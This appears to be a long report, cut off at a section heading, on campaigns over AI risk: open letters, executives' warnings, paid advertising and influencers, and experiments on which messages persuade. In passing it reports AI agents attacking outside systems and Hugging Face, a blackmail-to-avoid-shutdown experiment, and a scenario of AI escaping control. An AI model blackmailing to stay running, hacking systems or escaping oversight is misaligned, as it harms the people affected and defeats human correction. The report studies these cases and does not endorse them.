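Anthropic, the company whose leaders have pressed hardest for regulation, supplied about half of these signatures. The low share of signers at other companies doesn't show that staff there disagreed with the letter, since it had been public for less than a day and the headcounts include many people who don't work on AI research. The 96% who didn't sign can't be assumed to agree with it either.

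Industry opponents could use the same format. Days earlier, many of the largest technology companies had signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic did not sign it, Willison notes, and published its own position three days later. Companies that build products on free models, or sell the chips that run them, benefit from the policy the letter defended, so the signers' motives deserve the same scrutiny as those of the employees who signed the other letter.

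The American government only partly granted the request. On 29 September, Trump met AI executives at the White House, and six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they promised internal controls, independent auditors and efforts to stop their systems hacking others "in unintended ways". The accord included no mechanism for pacing development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

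The international half of the request had little more success. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal a few days later, although Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By then the hacking disclosures, worsening public concern and the approaching midterm elections were all pushing the administration to respond, so the accord cannot be attributed to the letter alone.

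### Launching a book and a scenario

Authors can plan a book launch much as organisers plan an open letter. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. The most visible product was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Nate Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published in September 2025. The title is the book's main claim, so reviews, interviews and bookshop displays repeated the claim whenever they named the book.

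The launch began months before the book went on sale. MIRI gathered endorsements from people outside the field, including the actor Stephen Fry and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. It also asked supporters to order early, because advance orders count towards first-week sales and so help a book reach the bestseller lists. The book reached the *New York Times* list. Interviews and talks followed, including the Harvard event where researchers surveyed the audience before and after. Soares and Yudkowsky also reached people who don't read books about AI. The science presenter Hank Green interviewed one of them in an unsponsored video on his YouTube channel, although he said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

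Opponents have blamed the message for violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, attributed the attack to the rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer found that an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. This suggests that the suspect may have read or heard of it, but doesn't show that the book caused the attack. Lehane also represents a company that the book's authors want to stop.

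*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, presents its warning as a month-by-month story of how AI that automates its own research could escape human control within a few years while the United States and China race each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander and three others for a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project. They had arranged prominent coverage for the first day, when the *New York Times* profiled the project and Kokotajlo and Alexander appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which many people in the AI industry follow. The careers charity 80,000 Hours later made a film about the scenario that drew millions of views on YouTube.

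Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. But when Douthat raised the idea of a pause, Vance worried that China would not pause too. He had taken from the scenario its picture of a race, which is also the main theme of campaigns for faster AI development, rather than the case for caution it was meant to make.

Neither MIRI nor the AI Futures Project appears to have published a launch budget, so nobody outside can compare cost with reach.

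### When company leaders give the warning

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, with safety standards and independent audits, and he wanted the rules to spare smaller companies. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall businesses pleading for regulation before.

The hearing also showed how a warning can change when someone else repeats it. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs. He said that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world" only after another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, complained that he had dodged the question.

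In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The figures were more quotable than an economist's range because they were simple and alarming and came from a man selling the product. Sanders repeated them for months. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build AI. Amodei's figures were a forecast, and part of the period they cover is still to come.

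In September 2026 Amodei went further and called for slower progress across the industry. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Altman joined the call the same day. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved with a fanaticism that would be dangerous in a more capable system. He feared that such a swarm might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

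His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

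David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, responded the next day that the companies were free to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he preferred to discipline AI developers through product liability, under which they pay for harm afterwards, and opposed a government approval system.

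Amodei followed up on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and wider measures to control the pace. He rejected a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) connected the timing to the midterm results, which gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

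### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Critics of the company leaders make two accusations that are often confused. The first is that the warnings are hype, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to attract investors and customers. Quartz made a version of this point when it called Amodei's January 2026 essay "a positioning statement" as well as a threat assessment. The second is regulatory capture, meaning that established companies want rules they can afford to follow but newcomers cannot. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in 2023 that big companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Both men invest in technology companies, many of which would probably benefit from lighter rules.

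The best reply to the theory that the warnings are hype is that they predate the commercial interest. Altman's sentence about humanity's survival predates OpenAI, and Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Hinton and Bengio have no comparable product to sell, and Hinton left a job to speak out. Kokotajlo denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories, though he sees "a real risk" of many people in the movement being too close to the companies.

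A leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The warning is some further evidence that the company takes these risks seriously, because misleading investors can lead to lawsuits. But lawyers also list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect the company later, and its bankers apparently saw no conflict between the warning and the valuation.

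A chief executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit the company. Separating sincere warnings from marketing therefore requires looking at cases where the warning conflicts with the company's interest.

OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for AI licensing in 2023, and a month later *Time* reported from official documents that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its AI Act. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind in those two years, and OpenAI could argue that American competition with China had sharpened. But a change of mind can't explain the EU lobbying, which overlapped with the warnings.

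Anthropic had looked more consistent, as its published proposals would let governments block dangerous models. In October 2026, however, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found that the bill would let the evaluators of AI models certify themselves, with no standards or licences. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a dangerous model. The judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer of blocking the model, but would not be instructed to weigh the harm of allowing it. The draft would also override state laws on the most advanced AI and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim, who edits a publication sympathetic to AI safety, nevertheless credited the bill with good provisions on company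 security and automated AI research.

The advocates who had been Anthropic's natural allies were furious, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who called himself "viscerally angry". Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its framework in legislative form. He said the pacing ideas were too new to include and that the company would revise the language on state law. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, and objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that Anthropic was still offering such a draft in September, the month Amodei called for a slowdown.

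Anthropic's lobbying fell short of its public position, but the draft bill doesn't fit the capture theory very well. A company trying to crush small rivals would want strict licences and expensive audits, whereas the bill made audits cheap and blocking orders rare. Hashim's explanation is that Anthropic was protecting itself from a hostile administration, which had forced it to withdraw two models for several weeks that summer. That would be ordinary corporate caution, but the criticism still stands because the weak rules would have applied to every other developer too.

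Sacks's challenge to slow down without asking for anything suggests also testing whether a company accepts a disadvantage to follow its own advice. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also announced, with the November essay, that it had put off training its next model. The delay of at least six weeks is a real disadvantage for a company competing with OpenAI and Google, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

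The *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### How much attention the warnings drew

Search data give a rough idea of whether readers, and not only newspaper editors, found the warnings interesting. Trippenbach and colleagues tracked searches for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation" from the first letters to the autumn of 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025. They rose when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and the story spread through the press.

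The researchers offer a psychological explanation. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to remember information unconnected to their lives. A parent can picture losing a child far more easily than human extinction, and a vivid case makes a danger seem common. The researchers acknowledge a counterexample in *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did move public opinion. They argue that its audience could draw on Hiroshima and the Second World War, while nobody has seen an AI takeover. If they are right, people may be more receptive to warnings about AI escaping control after the Hugging Face attack than they were in 2023.

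The search data support a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw. Search-trend services usually scale results against the busiest point on the chart, so "near zero" means few searches compared with the peak, not necessarily none. Someone worried about AI might also search for "is ChatGPT dangerous" and not be counted. The link to the Raine case is based only on timing, and most of the researchers are campaigners themselves.

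Even so, Sunak and von der Leyen were quoting the extinction statement in the autumn of 2023, when hardly anyone was searching for its subject. At least in that case, the warning reached heads of government from scientists and executives through the press and private meetings, with little sign of public demand for it.

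## Paid advertising and sponsored online creators

Organisers of open letters depend on editors to publicise them. From late 2025, both sides spent heavily to reach the public directly, buying issue advertising, which promotes a policy rather than a candidate, and paying people who already had an online following.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, had earlier launched a gentler campaign, the $25 million AI for America, to teach the public about the benefits of AI. The campaign's first television advert, "What If", showed AI helping to solve the biggest problems of the time, according to TechNet's *AI for America is a $25 million initiative*.

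### Advertising for a single federal rulebook

Build American AI, the non-profit in the Leading the Future network, wanted people to press Congress for a national AI policy that would override state laws. The network announced a $10 million campaign for this policy on 24 November 2025. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), which repeats a CNBC report, quotes the non-profit's executive director, Nathan Leamer, as seeing "broad public demand for congressional action and a uniform national approach to AI". The public does broadly favour regulation, but people who want rules don't necessarily want Congress to override the ones their state has passed.

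Some of the group's adverts on Google and Meta's platforms asked users to leave their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used the platforms' data to estimate that these adverts had drawn 10 to 12 million views by early March 2026 and cost $500,000 to $600,000. Build American AI then described the more than 500,000 people who had signed up as "grassroots" advocates. If nearly all of them came through the adverts, each sign-up cost about a dollar.

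It is hard to tell what the people who signed up thought they were supporting. One advert said "Congress must act now", and another asked viewers to back President Trump's call for a national standard. Someone who wanted much stricter rules for AI companies could have signed up after seeing either. Yet Transformer found that the letter the group drafted for supporters to send to legislators included the line "let's clear away unnecessary regulations", and that the group had never set out what its national standard should contain. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival Public First Action, called the list "vaporware".

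Even a list of lukewarm supporters is useful. Transformer compares such a list with Stand With Crypto, a non-profit created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Few of its members became effective organisers, but they let the industry talk about "crypto voters" instead of a handful of rich executives. Reporters who doubted that such voters existed still had to mention the group's numbers. Public First Action also chooses flattering labels, presenting itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was worth $380 billion at the time.

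Other conservative groups made the same demand of Congress. Building America's Future spent a six-figure sum on adverts for a single federal standard, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*. The $100 million campaign by Innovation Council Action, run by Trump's former deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, also covered data centres and the race with China. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* reported that the campaign's website quoted Trump saying of the AI race, "America is going to win it."

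AI companies spend far more than any of these groups on selling their products. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft spent $382.8 million on American television adverts for AI in 2025, according to data from the measurement firm iSpot cited in Tech Brew's *Fortune favors the lobbyists*. That is about 38 times the $10 million that Leading the Future announced, and it excludes online advertising. Consumer adverts mostly aim to win customers rather than change laws, but they may still affect the debate about AI risk, because people who have seen AI plan a family holiday may find it harder to see as dangerous.

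### Advertising for limits on AI

The Future of Life Institute launched its Protect What's Human campaign on 9 February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million. Hardin (2026) named Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina as the first targets in the announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, and promised each state an initial six- or seven-figure sum. Several of them were considering AI laws. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million, spent on prime-time local television, streaming services and social media, according to 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), a newsletter essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

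Two one-minute adverts led the campaign. In one, the narrator says that "our hands built America" and that a machine "can't take pride in a hard day's work", and the advert closes with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI." In the other, Combs reported in *'Protect what's human'*, the narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and whether they will be able to think for themselves.

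Neither the institute nor Combs quotes a line from the advert about extinction or any particular bill. The advert's demand to "regulate AI" is therefore about as general as Build American AI's "Congress must act now", and a viewer could agree with both. A voter who fears for children's friendships may support a law on companion chatbots, but that law would not stop a company from training a more powerful model. The institute's adverts could therefore win public support without doing much to achieve its aim of stopping companies from developing superintelligence.

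Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, endorsed the campaign. She was already a campaigner, having brought the first American lawsuit of its kind against a chatbot company and testified before Congress. This weakens the Huxiu essay's objection that the institute turned a private tragedy into political weight for an $8 million lobbying effort. A better objection is that viewers can learn little from one terrible case about how common such cases are.

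In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project aimed at conservatives. It began with more than $7 million of advertising supporting four Republicans who had backed AI safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* named them as Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that some of the money would pay for polling on conservative attitudes to AI.

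The group's co-founder Chris Stewart said that AI companies had spent millions telling Washington that any guardrail was an attack on innovation, and that "Republicans know better". He presented support for regulation as a matter of party pride, which could help a Republican politician who wanted to disagree with the White House. Donalds, Cotton and Moody were also seeking office in 2026, so the adverts helped their sponsor's allies at election time even if no narrator asked viewers to vote for them.

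### How the frames changed

Safety groups moved away from extinction quite quickly in their mass advertising, partly because of campaigners' own research. The Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, but less than four months later its adverts were about farmers, carpenters and children on bicycles. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Seismic Foundation had found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

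The wider "pro-human" coalition made the same choice. In *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), the campaign group Ekō asked people to sign a declaration organised with the institute. The petition's complaints include technology that can "addict our children" and rising energy and healthcare bills. It also mentions "runaway AI", but among many grievances that are more familiar to readers.

The Future of Life Institute still makes its older argument. Its *Take action* page offers supporters an essay by its head, Anthony Aguirre, urging governments to "close the gates" on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. Its page for video makers still opens with the extinction statement. In September 2026 the institute added a list of preferred topics to that page, with the "race-to-replace" first, then escalating harms, then loss of control. Anyone can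 find the institute's real demand on its website, which weakens any charge of concealment. It has mainly changed which part of the argument it pays to show people who weren't looking for it.

Acceleration campaigns had moved from TechNet's theme of general benefits to China and the burden of differing state laws. By the summer of 2026, neither theme clearly addressed the objections of voters who disliked data centres being built near them. Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, a critical newsletter, reported that majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters opposed the building boom. Build American AI posted that "Data centers are not evil" and described them as "job providers" and "service providers".

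At the end of August the group announced a data centre campaign beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group had about $50 million in cash and planned to spend millions on advertising, local organising, research and publicity. Its new message was that the United States should lead the world in AI while protecting "families, communities and the environment". The group now praised Texas for making companies pay for the infrastructure they use, which was odd because it had complained about state-by-state rules. The industry may benefit more from a state regulation that calms local opposition than from consistently opposing state regulation.

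Companies had already tried this approach. Tech Brew reported that Meta spent $6 million on television adverts about the jobs that data centres create. That is three quarters of the maximum budget for Protect What's Human. By autumn 2026 both sides were promising to protect families, but they disagreed about whether AI companies threatened families or provided for them.

### How sponsors recruit, brief and pay creators

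A sponsor can hire an online creator for one post, back a creator for months, or sponsor an episode of an established programme. The creator brings an audience that already trusts them. ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, had a small audience of its own on YouTube. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the group's own videos from 2025 and 2026 had attracted just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's SciShow drew 1.8 million.

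Build American AI bought individual posts. The Huxiu essay, citing WIRED, describes offers of $5,000 a video to TikTok creators with mid-sized followings. The creators received a script arguing that safety regulation would make the United States lose the technology race, and were paid within days. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, also drawing on WIRED, adds that the organisers encouraged influencers to link Chinese AI with risks to jobs, data privacy and national security. Some posts simply promoted American AI.

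Protect What's Human also used creators. According to the Huxiu essay, its agency was People First, a marketing company which the essay does not connect with Public First. The recruitment page was aimed at builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, and repeated the themes of hard work, family, faith and freedom. Creators submitted a draft, revised it, posted it and were paid 10 to 15 working days later. In *Support for Veterans*, People First describes a similar process for an unrelated campaign and tells applicants to "follow the campaign direction". It accepts people however few followers they have, so it is paying for a type of person as much as for an audience.

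Safety funders have also offered longer arrangements with fewer instructions. The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator had funded 30 projects by the time of The Philadelphia Inquirer's report, and its application form listed planned funding of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output in that time to be about AI's effects on society. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* describes another programme, which offered 20 people three months of paid, full-time work. Fellows keep more control over their scripts than someone paid $5,000 to read out a brief, but they know which subjects the funder favours.

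Creators often sharpen the message without being told to. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel covers AI dangers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot used blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, after which it reached 10 million views. The experiment does show that the models were capable of blackmail, but viewers can easily miss the limits of such experiments. As the Huxiu essay points out, some models blackmailed an executive in 96% of trials, but only after the researchers had closed off nearly every legitimate alternative. None did so in the control condition, where the model faced no threat and no conflict over goals, and Anthropic had never seen the behaviour in real use.

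In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety advertised for a social media manager, at a salary of $120,000 to $160,000, who would find creators and video editors to repost its material. The advertisement called this task "build the amplifier network".

### Which sponsors have to identify themselves

American television stations must tell viewers who paid for an advert, so viewers of a Build American AI commercial could learn the group's name, though not who its donors were. Rules for online creators are weaker. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, tells endorsers to disclose payment clearly, but its guidance is about selling products and services and probably does not cover a non-profit's sponsored post about legislation. The Federal Election Commission has declined to require influencers to disclose that a political group paid them.

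Platforms fill part of the gap with their own disclosure rules. YouTube, for example, makes creators declare paid promotions and then shows viewers a short notice. Viewers learn from a general notice like this, or from the word "ad" in a caption, that somebody paid, but not who. The brand behind a shampoo ad is usually obvious, but a video praising American AI could be funded by a chip company, a super PAC's non-profit or a government agency, and viewers would judge it differently in each case.

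European rules are stricter. British law bans political advertising on television and radio, including adverts meant to change the law, so the Future of Life Institute could not have broadcast Protect What's Human there. Britain's advertising regulator also expects creators to label posts that an advertiser pays for and controls. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required political adverts to identify their sponsor, whether they aim to influence elections or legislation. Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU rather than follow those rules.

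The largest documented failure to disclose payments was on the social network X. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to link to articles about AI over more than a year. Most gave no sign of being paid. The most common themes were attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and support for the Trump administration's policy on chips and China, including Nvidia's sales there.

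Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which criticises AI companies, but readers can check its method. The investigator, Philip Dowdell, followed the shortened links in the posts and found that they passed through the same tracking address before reaching the article. Several pieces of evidence connected that address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for each click or action. Some of the final web addresses contained the tag "urban_legend". An old copy of the firm's software included terms promising creators fees for "Conversions", and one influencer who had shared over a hundred such links publicly invited others to sign up.

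This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns and paid the influencers. It doesn't establish who hired Urban Legend, which declined to comment. Nvidia benefited from several of the campaigns, but so did the administration whose policy they defended. Radauskas (2026) presented the payments as fact in the headline *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, whereas Dowdell had written "likely". One post did carry an advertising label and mention Build American AI, so at least one participant knew how to disclose a sponsor. Three of the promoted articles argued for caution about AI, so someone may also have paid for safety messages without disclosing it.

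The clearest case on the safety side comes from Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube audience. In September 2026 she said that a lobbying agency had offered her a high fee to argue that AI would destroy humanity. According to the Huxiu essay, the agency wouldn't name its client and had already written the script, including the papers she should cite and the fear she should show. She refused. Her account is the only evidence, and nobody has traced the offer to an organisation. If it is accurate, the client wanted the credibility of an independent scientist without letting her know who was making the request.

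On its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, the Future of Life Institute requires every creator it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". That wording leaves creators much of the choice about how to disclose, and a funder's rule helps only if someone checks the posts.

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses another safety group, Humans First, of leaving its effective altruist founders off its website. The omission would matter because Humans First presents itself as a voice for everyday Americans. But the newsletter's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, is also senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, and Model Republic found Urban Legend's influencers promoting his articles. Readers needed to know about both connections to judge the accusation.

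### What views, clicks and costs can show

Campaigners publish much more about their budgets than about how widely their ads and sponsored videos were seen. The figures below come from the sponsors, the platforms and journalists, and the platforms don't all count a "view" the same way.

| Material | Cost | Reported audience |
|---|---|---|
| Build American AI's sign-up adverts | $500,000–600,000 | 10–12 million views |
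| Protect What's Human | Up to $8 million planned | No public figure known |
| Public First Action's Republican adverts | Over $7 million planned | No public figure known |
| ControlAI's paid YouTube collaboration | Not known | 1.6 million views |
| ControlAI's SciShow episode | Not known | 1.8 million views |

Only the first row allows any calculation. Build American AI paid four to six cents a view, and roughly one view in twenty added a name to its list. This is an efficient way to collect contact details, but Google and Meta try to show such adverts to the users most likely to respond, so the list may have been cheap only because their software was good at finding people who already agreed.

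The most detailed attempt to compare costs comes from the safety side. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) estimated how much viewing time AI safety YouTube channels produced per dollar. They multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share of it that people typically watched, assumed to be 33% unless the creator supplied better data. They then multiplied the result by scores for how influential the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message, and how closely that message matched what the funder wanted people to hear. The last score runs from −1 to 1, so a popular video urging faster AI development could receive a negative value.

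By this measure, good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying to promote an existing YouTube video bought about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar, as did a Super Bowl advert. Paying people the average global wage to watch would have bought ten. Part of this large gap comes from the scores. The rating for the audience of Robert Miles, an early maker of AI safety videos, was 12 times the average, because everyone asked had named him and three people credited him with their choice of career. Someone with different priorities could score the same videos differently and get a different ranking.

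The raw figures were also shaky. One creator said his viewing time had been underestimated by a factor of ten, and that his corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch rejected his lower estimate of costs because it left out weeks of unpaid work. The creator also noticed that all 17 million views on the Future of Life Institute's channel had been credited to its podcast, although most were for short films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. He put the podcast's own total at about one million. He also warned that some podcasts bought views through advertising, and that a video with 20,000 views and 50 likes had probably done so. Abramovitch accepted that the podcast figures had a wide margin of error but did not object to bought views, since the cost of the advertising was already counted.

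Their dispute is about how long people watched. In a comment on the work, Percy pointed out that YouTube offers no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or did anything differently, and suggested that "cost per view" would be a more accurate description than effectiveness. The SciShow episode's 1.8 million views, for example, don't show how many viewers became more worried. Clicks have the same weakness, because someone may click on an advert in agreement, curiosity or irritation. To find out whether the material changed anyone's mind, a sponsor would need a randomised experiment.

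## Experiments on which messages change minds

Since 2025, academics, campaign groups and consultancies have published tests that go further than counting views. The tests measure four things: worry (what people say troubles them about AI), preference (which message they pick as the most compelling), persuasion (whether a message changes their opinion) and action (whether they do something, such as signing a petition). Campaigners often quote evidence for one as if it proved another.

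### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Critics of the 2023 pause letter argued that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI companies are already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested that argument in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI.

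According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, headlines about AI threatening humanity's survival made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Even after reading them, people remained much more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that readers can worry about extinction and discrimination at once, because the study randomly assigned headlines to a large sample. Warnings of extinction could still crowd out discrimination in newspapers and government, where front-page space and ministers' time are limited. Hoes and Gilardi also measured only concern, and people can be concerned about a risk without supporting a law to address it.

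*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Over about an hour, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin put objections to him for another 35, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin wrote the paper, so one author of the study was also the speaker. The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards.

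People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard "a little" about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. If the newcomers had been guessing, some should have lowered their estimates too, so something at the event probably led them to raise them. It may have been the argument, or the awkwardness of disagreeing with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour, although the survey was anonymous.

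The survey had no control group, and its sample was unusual. About 180 people attended, but the researchers could match before-and-after answers for only 89. Those 89 started with an average estimate three times the 16% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey.

### Which warnings people choose

Trippenbach and colleagues ran a MaxDiff survey asking 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The messages covered six themes, with three on each. Among the themes, jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last.

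The full results are more mixed than that ranking suggests. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. These weapons are also a catastrophic risk, so respondents were not simply indifferent to catastrophe. People aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth of the six themes. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, in which a speaker says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero.

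The test used only three sentences per theme, so one clumsy sentence could lower a whole theme's score, and the low score for extinction might partly reflect weak sentences. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme mattered more than its phrasing, but so few examples can only partly support that claim. They call the exercise "experimental validation", although they only asked people to predict what would move them.

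People are often wrong about which messages work. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a test of climate messages in which people said beforehand that they would respond best to gentle, polite ones. But when the researchers showed adverts to 350,000 people on Facebook, urgent instructions combined with pictures of climate damage got the strongest response. The response was measured in clicks, which are a weak form of action, but still something people did.

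### Which warnings make people willing to act

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomised experiment to measure willingness to act. It tested 11 arguments about the harms of AI on 3,467 British adults. On the lab's index of willingness to act, the argument about environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to relationships 38. Extinction came last with 14.

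The environmental argument scored exactly 100 and the bottom argument scored more than zero, so the index probably expresses each result as a share of the best one. On that reading, the extinction argument had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental argument, but the index does not show how big either effect was. If the environmental argument raised willingness to act by ten points, extinction raised it by 1.4. If the environmental argument raised it by only two points, extinction raised it by 0.3, and the differences across the whole ranking would be too small for a trial of this size to detect. If each participant read one argument, only about 300 people would have read each of the 11. The gap between the top and the bottom is therefore more believable than the order of the arguments in between.

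More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Of the results in these tests of AI messages, this comes closest to measuring political action. But the figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show that the environmental argument led to more signatures than the others, or how many people would have signed without reading anything. Signing a petition at the end of an online survey also takes much less effort than going to a meeting.

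In Waging Nonviolence's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (2026), Social Change Lab reported that anger was more closely associated with action than fear or anxiety was. The lab randomly assigned arguments, not emotions, so this association doesn't show that making people angry would lead them to act. People already inclined to protest may simply report more anger.

The lab has interests on both the AI safety and the environmental side. In its funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. It also listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors and noted that its founder had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest movement. Registering the plan limited the lab's freedom to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, but it couldn't ensure that the lab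 wrote all 11 arguments equally well. People with a background in climate campaigning might write a better argument about the environment than about superintelligence.

### Warnings from company leaders and a real incident

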